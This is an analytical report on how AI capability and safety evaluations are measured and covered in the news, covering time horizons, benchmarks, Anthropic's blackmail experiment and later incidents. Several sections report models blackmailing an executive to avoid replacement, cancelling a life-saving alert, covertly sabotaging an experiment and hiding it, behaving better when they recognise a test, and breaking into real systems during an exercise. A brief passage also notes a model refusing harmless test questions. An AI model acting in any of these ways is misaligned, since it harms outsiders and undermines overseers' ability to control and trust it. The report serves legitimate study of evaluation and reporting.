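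*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not rule out that METR had stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which might change the trend.

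In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying a time horizon by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. He recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Understanding AI had calculated that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, but that figure is a ratio of human times, about three hours divided by two seconds, and doesn't measure how much harder the tasks are for AI.

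### Where the trend stands

On METR's January 2026 tasks, time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. On 20 November, METR published new measurements that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) on how well models do the kinds of work that AI research and development requires. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that draws on The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. Horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3 times a year, while those that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the exact horizon lengths are less certain than the upward trend.

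Models did worse on tasks that a computer could not grade. METR asked them to design AI evaluations that its own staff might use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

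Faisal's headline gives both results, since it continues "but It Still Fails the Judgment Test". It leaves out that the models finish the week-long tasks only some of the time and that the tasks are mostly software and AI research. His report and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's long-run figure was about seven months. Readers of either report would think that the trend had continued at the same rate, when it has become much faster.

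Forecasters have also predicted too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January 2026 her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Less than two months after making that forecast, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. By November, the horizon Faisal reports was close to her 80th percentile, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

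The sharpest criticism came a day after METR's update. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared the chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how models perform on their own employees' work. At 80% success, the time horizon was about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine in Google's. Estimates derived from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times longer. However, METR did not measure those longer horizons. Naam and others extrapolated them by converting scores on another index into METR hours. Employees' requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some may be impossible.

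Other evidence supports his general point. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's staff found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, but METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

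Defenders reply that the trend does not depend on the 50% threshold. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, points out that the 80% version of the chart has shorter horizons but the same exponential shape. This is weaker support than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements. The evidence for fast growth on checkable software tasks is still strong. How much of that growth carries over to ordinary office work is unknown, and the companies' internal data suggest that much of it has not yet.

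### Testing older models

Academic papers on language models usually test models that are already behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far behind they are. They searched a database of academic papers and found 112,303 published between January 2022 and April 2026 that used words such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM" (large language model). A language model then selected 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

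They scored the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 has 150 points. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap is growing by about four points a year.

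The figure of 10.45 is partly guesswork because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most papers. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read gave one. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Authors who report the date may also take more care to test a recent model, so the smaller figure can't simply replace the larger one. By either figure, the typical paper tested a model some way behind the best. Gringras and Salahshoor did not establish why, but they suggest publication delays and lack of access to models as possible reasons.

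A gap of this kind would do little harm if the papers drew conclusions only about the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI as a class (confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In their invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and the weekend newspaper says that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either would reasonably conclude that no AI system is good at diagnosis.

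The delay between testing and publication affects negative findings most. If an old model can summarise a contract, a newer one almost certainly can too, but a finding that AI cannot summarise contracts may be out of date before a journal publishes it.

A test score depends on the settings as well as the model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and users can often switch this off or limit it. Among papers on such models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was on. The shortfall between a model's performance on a test and its best performance is called the elicitation gap, and it can be larger than the difference between one version of a model and the next. Small losses also compound. If each of nine settings preserves only 95% of the model's performance, the test captures 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% each,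 it captures 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this only as an illustration, since in practice the settings interact.

Their audit is limited because it probably covers about 60% of the relevant papers and a language model did most of the reading. They also did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the published failures a newer model would avoid. The paper's full title includes the phrase "Capability Misrepresentation", but a footnote explains that they don't mean any researcher acted in bad faith. They propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, as a remedy.

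### The "collapse" of reasoning models

The best-known recent underclaim began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), a paper from Apple. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

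On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models. On puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning helped. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model, which the abstract calls a "complete accuracy collapse". Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The team acknowledged that the puzzles were a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

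The *Guardian*'s headline said the collapse affected "advanced AI" facing "complex problems", without mentioning the puzzles or the particular models tested. Gary Marcus asked on his blog whether the paper was a knockout blow for language models. The paper's title had already invited such readings, because it makes a claim about whether the models think, while the experiments measured whether their answers were right.

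Critics soon found faults in the tests. Alex Lawsen wrote a short reply, with Claude Opus listed as a co-author, arguing that models had run out of room to write their answers. He also argued that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. When he asked for a short program to generate the moves, models did well. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors. The length limit can't explain every failure. Claude was already failing at ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, whose solutions take about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, well within the 64,000 it could write.

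A Spanish team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated two of the puzzles more carefully a month later and found that each side was partly right. Models handled river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles had a solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Their system gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. With this setup, the model solved a much larger puzzle than the size at which the reasoning models had failed. The result doesn't show that it could have devised the strategy or kept track of the puzzle by itself.

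Newer models have made the broader headline impossible to defend. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The narrower finding, that models make mistakes when they carry out long, simple procedures, has held up better. In 2026 Google researchers examined wrong answers to easy questions and found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while following a simple written procedure. The companies' smallest models made 111 of these mistakes. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one.

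### Percentiles and the people behind them

An AI's percentile on a test depends on which people it is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Newspapers widely repeated the figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the percentile seemed to come from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that GPT-4 ranked at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time candidates, and at about the 48th and the 15th among those who had passed. GPT-4's total score, which was still a pass, was the same in each comparison.

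### Best performance and reliable performance

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the Google study that found the 132 slips, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The team kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong during development and at least three of four people had got the original version right. They then wrote close variants of each question, making 136 families of four.

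Each model answered every question six times, without tools, and the team reports several scores from the same answers. Suppose a model gets three questions in a family right all six times and the fourth right five times. It was correct on 23 of 24 attempts, so its single-try accuracy is 96%. The strictest score is the chance that it gets all four questions right four times in a row. The three questions it always got right don't lower that chance. For the fourth, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and only five of them leave out the mistake, so the strictest score is 5/15, or 33%.

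Across all the questions, the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and each got at least one answer right in every family. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. People answering the original questions once, without a calculator or other aids, were right 90.8% of the time. They did not answer 16 times, so there is no strict human score to compare with the models' scores. The choice of questions also tends to raise the human scores and lower the models' scores, because the team removed questions that too many people got wrong and kept only questions that some model had failed.

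Claude Opus 5.5 shows how far apart honest headlines about one model can be:

| Possible headline | Result for Claude Opus 5.5 | What a reader would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can solve almost every easy problem" | At least one of 16 answers right in 99.3% of families | How often it is right |
| "AI matches people on simple questions" | 91.2% right on one try, against 90.8% for people | The two groups did not answer exactly the same questions |
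| "AI fails more than a third of simple tests" | All 16 answers right in only 63.0% of families | One mistake in 16 counts as a failure |

Changing the reasoning setting could lead to a fourth headline. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on the strict measure with minimal reasoning and 44.7% with high reasoning effort. A paper that named the model but not the setting, like most of those in the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, could have reported either number.

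About three quarters of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position in a picture. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. Without those refusals, its strict score would have been 67.4%.

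## The blackmail test and how it was reported

Unlike time horizons and puzzle scores, which measure what a model gets right, some evaluations measure how a model behaves when it has a choice of actions. The best known is a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which language models managed a fictional company's email and blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Many people heard about it as news that AI will blackmail people to survive.

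### What a behaviour test measures

A language model has to write only one threatening email to show that it can, and nobody needed an experiment to find that out. How often it writes one depends on the pressures and options in the scenario as well as on the model. Researchers looking for dangerous behaviour often adjust the scenario until the behaviour appears, and then count how often it recurs. The rate they get belongs to that scenario. The rate in ordinary use is

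rate in use = Σ P(s) × P(blackmail | s)

where the sum runs over every situation s that users put the model in, and P(s) is the share of sessions in which that situation arises. Suppose the test situation arises in one session in ten million, and no other situation leads to blackmail. A model that blackmails 96% of the time in the test would then do it about once in ten million sessions. Anthropic measured the 96% and did not estimate how common the situation is.

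### The scenario and its results

Anthropic first described the blackmail scenario in May 2025 in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. In June, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*, covering 16 models from several companies. In the scenario, the model had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, and could read and send email. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair.

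Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, but it was the lowest only among these five models. Another news report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, notes that some models did so less often, and that Anthropic left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they frequently misunderstood the scenario.

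According to Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, Claude's blackmail rate fell to 86% when it faced replacement but its goals did not conflict with the company's. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. In a more extreme version of the test, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

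Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. The programmer and blogger Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes another of their caveats, that the prompt may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect. A model that reads about an affair and a shutdown in the same few emails may infer that it is supposed to connect them. Models blackmailed more often when they wrote that the situation was real than when they wrote that it was a test.

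The researchers also made bolder claims. They called the similar results across companies a sign of "a more fundamental risk", and wrote that the models "calculated" misbehaviour as the best path. The models often weighed the affair as leverage in their written reasoning, which supports the second claim to some extent, but that reasoning may not be a faithful record of how they reached their decisions.

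People outside Anthropic have since repeated the experiment. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on LessWrong, covers about 7,000 responses from 22 models. In an earlier round of the same project, permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of one small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside Anthropic's own runs, but readers can learn little about a model from a blackmail rate quoted without its prompt.

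### What the headlines kept

The test setting was the first detail to be dropped, and some headlines already omitted it in May 2025. On the same day, readers could see Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) and Nolan's Fortune report, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025). Nolan's headline sounds like an account of a real engineer, though the summary under it calls the test fictional. A month later, FOX 10 Phoenix's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* explained the simulations and included a section on what is still unknown, but it didn't report how often the models behaved this way.

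Claude turned to blackmail in 96% of repeated runs of one scenario. By May 2026, Fortune (2026) had changed this to "up to 96% of scenarios", and The Jerusalem Post to "96% of tested scenarios". A reader of these versions would think that the researchers had tried many different situations and that Claude had used blackmail in nearly all of them.

| Report | Wording | Is the test setting in that wording? |
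|---|---|---|
| Semafor, May 2025 | "resorts to blackmail in simulations" | Yes |
| Nolan, May 2025 | "threatened to reveal engineer's affair" | No, but in the summary below |
| Nolan, June 2025 | "up to 96% blackmail rate" | No, but in the summary below |
| FOX 10 Phoenix, June 2025 | "willing to let humans die" | No, but in the first sentence |
| Fortune, May 2026 | "up to 96% of scenarios" | Partly, with the wrong unit |
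| The Jerusalem Post, 2026 | "96% of tested scenarios" | Yes, with the wrong unit |

The claim that AI will blackmail "to survive" also adds a motive. Lynch reported that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goals and the company's was enough to produce harmful behaviour. Models sometimes described survival as a means to their assigned goal. One wrote that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve American interests afterwards. The 86% rate is the best evidence for a survival motive, because in that version of the test the company's plans did not conflict with Claude's goal.

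Staged results can be recorded alongside real events. In April 2026 the OECD added *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) to its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the entry, which concerns Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, no real-world harm occurred.

### "Visceral enough to land with people"

The story spread widely partly because Anthropic wanted it to. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who told Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. Lynch gave a more ordinary reason when the study came out, writing in a post that the team published to alert the AI field before such behaviour appeared outside the laboratory (quoted in the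 forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*).

Both reasons can be true, and neither changes what the models did. But a team that wants a vivid result will choose blackmail over a duller failure, so the choice of example doesn't show which failures are most likely. A comment piece in Fortune (2025) defended the disclosure, arguing that hiding bad test results would breed mistrust, but complained about "fear-mongering headlines".

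### Sacks's criticism

The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called the study irresponsible in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He made four claims that can be checked separately.

He said the researchers had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get the result. Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* shows that Lynch himself said something similar, that the team went through "hundreds of prompts" before Claude blackmailed anyone. But Lynch added that the finished prompts then produced blackmail in other companies' leading models, which the team had not used to develop the prompts. If the prompts had exploited some quirk of Claude's, they should have failed on those models.

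Sacks also said that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the set-up. The researchers concede that they removed the ethical ways to avoid replacement, but the model could still accept being replaced. In a fifth of its runs, GPT-4.1 did not blackmail anyone.

His third claim was that the AI was following instructions, not scheming. Nobody instructed the models to blackmail anyone, and according to FOX 10 Phoenix many did so even when told not to cause harm. He has a point about the goal, though, because a model that treats "serve American interests" as overriding everything else is following an instruction far too literally, and several of the written justifications read that way.

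Finally, he said that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour "in the wild". No public case matches the scenario, in which a model blackmails someone to avoid being replaced. The closest case involves matplotlib, a widely used software library, where an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code change. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

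Defenders of the study say critics like Sacks want it to answer a question it wasn't designed to answer. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, another LessWrong post, argues that such tests are meant to show whether a behaviour exists and which framings bring it out, not what a model usually does. The post also suggests measuring how long skilled people need to elicit the behaviour, to give a better idea of how likely it is. By that measure, needing hundreds of prompts would be a result worth publishing alongside the 96% blackmail rate.

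The defence is sound for the claim that widely sold models could blackmail someone without being told to, but not for "AI will blackmail to survive", which is a statement about what models usually do. Reassurance can also go too far. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic's Claude AI model*, published after an Anthropic policy chief discussed the tests in 2026, reports experts' view that models in such tests can produce disturbing text without "any real intent or ability to act". Intent is hard to establish, but a model that can send email can send a threat.

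### Anthropic's explanation of the cause

The strongest argument for the test is that it led Anthropic to a fault in its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 8 May 2026) reported that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When put in charge of an email account, the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

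Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Training experimental models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Training on near-copies of the test worked surprisingly badly at first. Examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three staged tests from 22% to 15%, and examples in which it also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%. The best method used conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. It matched the result of the near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the text and improved behaviour more on a broader set of tests.

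Anthropic's public statement was simpler. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believes the original source of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov and colleagues never trained a model without such text to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Their experiments show that good stories help, which makes the explanation plausible. But their main conclusion is that the safety training had a gap.

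### Perfect scores

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, as The Next Web (2026) and others reported. Some accounts also said that Anthropic had removed the behaviour altogether. Kutasov and colleagues write that a score of zero reflects their current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

They also disclose that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios similar to the test, the only released models for which this was true. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The zero scores of Opus 4.5 and its successors are better evidence because those models were not trained on such similar scenarios. Models trained on text from after June 2025 may still have been exposed to descriptions of the well-known blackmail test.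 Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models whose original training came before the study's publication.

The J-space paper of July 2026 showed that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempts blackmail once researchers have removed its internal directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Anthropic described Claude as having "privately noticed" that the scene was staged, but this was often visible in the model's written reasoning, where it called the situation a test in 71% of normal runs, compared with 3% after the removal. Anthropic fairly wrote that the original good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by the model's knowledge that it was in a test. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, so the finding doesn't show that Claude behaves well only when watched. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised this scenario more readily than other models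 would, because it had practised on similar ones.

### New staged failures

Lynch's team looked for other failures in the summer of 2026, including covert sabotage and help with fraud. In one scenario, a fictional AI laboratory was about to run an experiment that the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid its interference once. None of the other ten models hid interference in a combined 200 runs.

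Lynch and colleagues warn that their search aimed at finding failures and that they had tuned the scenario on particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Twenty runs per model, they say, can show that a behaviour recurs but can't rank models. Their method for calculating uncertainty makes the reason clear. For a model that never misbehaves in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

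z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

which comes to 16% for n = 20. A model with a clean record in this scenario could still sabotage the experiment about one time in six.

Coverage of the follow-up was more careful than coverage in 2025, at least in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). It described how Claude kept raising a safety concern after a "simulated version" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected it, and coached an employee on whistleblowing. It also said that these were not real incidents. The comparison is uneven, though, because blackmail is easier to turn into a headline than whistleblowing.

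### Incidents on real systems

Ten days after that report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems. Axios mentioned both the break-ins and the testing in its headline, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

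A later assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target, and went on to attack it.

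Anthropic first said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so the first account had understated the problem. Anthropic now blames two faults: reading evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

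Misbehaviour also occurs in everyday use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened during real work. The cases come mainly from AI companies' own safety reports, so they don't show how often misbehaviour happens.

These incidents show that AI agents sometimes harm outsiders while pursuing a task, and that misbehaviour isn't limited to fictional office scenarios. They don't support the claim that AI will blackmail to survive. In the four cases Anthropic examined, the models were trying to finish an exercise, and the matplotlib agent was trying to get its code accepted. The 2025 headlines would have led readers to expect an AI defending its own existence. Anthropic's tests before release also gave no warning of anything this serious. The company had never set a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation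 with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds.

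## Company announcements, news reports, professional briefings and AI summaries

Most of what the public heard about the blackmail tests and the break-ins started with announcements by Anthropic. The best evidence on how an announcement changes a finding comes from medicine, where researchers have compared the paper, the press release and the news story for hundreds of studies.

### Press releases and health news

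*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers they described and 668 related news stories. The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and claims about people based on research on animals or cells. A release or story counted as exaggerated only if it went further than the paper did. Coders rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top.

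Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in the first six months of 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Study | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | Sumner and colleagues | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
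| Advice to readers | Bratton and colleagues | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Causal claims | Sumner and colleagues | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Causal claims | Bratton and colleagues | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| From animals or cells to people | Sumner and colleagues | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| From animals or cells to people | Bratton and colleagues | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

The last column compares odds. When a 2011 release inflated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, so the odds were 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3. When the release did not, 18% of the stories still did, so the odds were 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. The first odds are roughly 20 times the second, but the stories were only about four and a half times as likely to exaggerate (81% compared with 18%).

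These figures are correlations, so journalists who never saw the release might have drawn the same inflated conclusion from the paper. But Sumner and colleagues cite other evidence that releases are the main source of science news, including quotes and facts that appear in both the releases and the stories. They don't put most of the blame on press officers, because scientists usually help to draft the releases and have to approve them. In a small survey, a surprising number of scientists said their own releases had gone further than the science justified.

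In the second study, the link between press releases and news stories held up for causal claims and for claims about people, but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues think this may be because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible journalist may add a warning not to eat too much of it, and the coders had to count that warning as exaggeration because it wasn't in the paper. Claims about people may have dropped because most of the universities had by then promised to mention animal research in their press releases.

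Exaggerating may not attract much more coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with inflated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues found almost no difference, but they also describe a Dutch study of 129 releases from 2015 in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) asked the same questions about releases from leading journals, rather than university press offices, and found broadly similar results.

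### When the researcher is also the seller

Universities compete for attention, but they don't usually sell what they study. When Anthropic announces a finding about Claude, it is describing the product that funds its research. It also employs the researchers, publishes the paper, writes the blog post and makes the video.

The Cardiff team's method would miss much of the resulting exaggeration. It compares the press release with the paper, so it relies on someone outside having checked the paper. AI companies often publish papers on their own websites, without peer review, on the same day as the announcement. The J-space paper's title had already stretched a result about Claude to "language models", so a blog post that repeated the title would count as accurate. Anthropic invited outside commentaries on that paper, and some led to new experiments. But Anthropic chose the commentators, whereas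 a journal's editor chooses the reviewers and can reject the paper.

When one organisation fills every role, it can also understate a problem. Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins made the problem look smaller than it was, and Anthropic itself later corrected the explanation.

Peer-reviewed papers aren't a neutral baseline either. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted how often 139 words such as "novel", "robust" and "promising" appeared in the abstracts of 17 million papers published since 2000. The words became more common in all 23 fields they studied, and the increase sped up after 2023, when words typical of AI-written text also spread. Signs of AI use were especially strong in computer science and engineering. The count is crude because the list includes "significant" and "effective", which may describe a result accurately.

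Machine learning researchers tend to see hype as coming from outside their field, but in interviews by Gallagher and colleagues they also described conditions within it that encourage overclaiming. According to a summary published by the University of Notre Dame, which runs the ethics laboratory that funded the interviews, the researchers complained of news coverage that inflates both hopes and fears, and of a public whose ideas about AI come from films such as *The Terminator*. They also said that they move from one big conference deadline to the next, and that the resulting papers are less polished and contain more errors. They have trouble explaining their work to people in other fields, where the same terms mean different things, a problem Gallagher calls "terminology drift" in *AI Through the Experts' Eyes*, a 2026 book based on the interviews. Some now publicize their own work through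 videos and social media as part of the job.

Interviews can show what researchers believe about hype but not where it starts. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) puts more of the responsibility on the research community. It argues that popular images of AI influence how researchers imagine and describe their own systems, and that journalists may lack the background to characterise a system correctly even when a researcher describes it precisely. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), which gives language researchers recommendations for dealing with the press, notes that they get little support in explaining work that people discuss in ambiguous words such as "reason" and "understand".

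### Whether AI news is uncritical

Media researchers seem to have reached conflicting conclusions about AI news. They have studied it mostly through content analysis, in which trained coders record features such as tone, topic and sources for a sample of articles.

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, summarises research on how the news media cover AI. A British study from 2018 found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were prompted by a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that AI coverage was optimistic and included few critics, and a review of 30 studies found that most coverage was positive and treated AI as an economic story. Nielsen concludes that coverage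 often takes the industry's claims at face value. He also reports that many people who work in technology instead see journalists as relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots.

Two later studies found more criticism than this suggests. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a summary of their article, the newspapers reported on struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens rather than simply amplifying hype.

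Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Few articles made grand promises, and these were usually limited to a sentence or two connected with someone developing the product. Disappointment was more common, as in a *New York Times* article on how far IBM's Watson had fallen short of its promises.

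Much of the disagreement comes from the studies covering different periods. Coverage of AI in the three American papers peaked in 2019 and then fell, so Vicsek and colleagues sampled a quiet period, while the British study sampled a period of rising coverage. Magalhães and Smit covered the launch of ChatGPT and the arguments that followed. None of these three studies includes the blackmail stories of 2025 or the J-space headlines of 2026.

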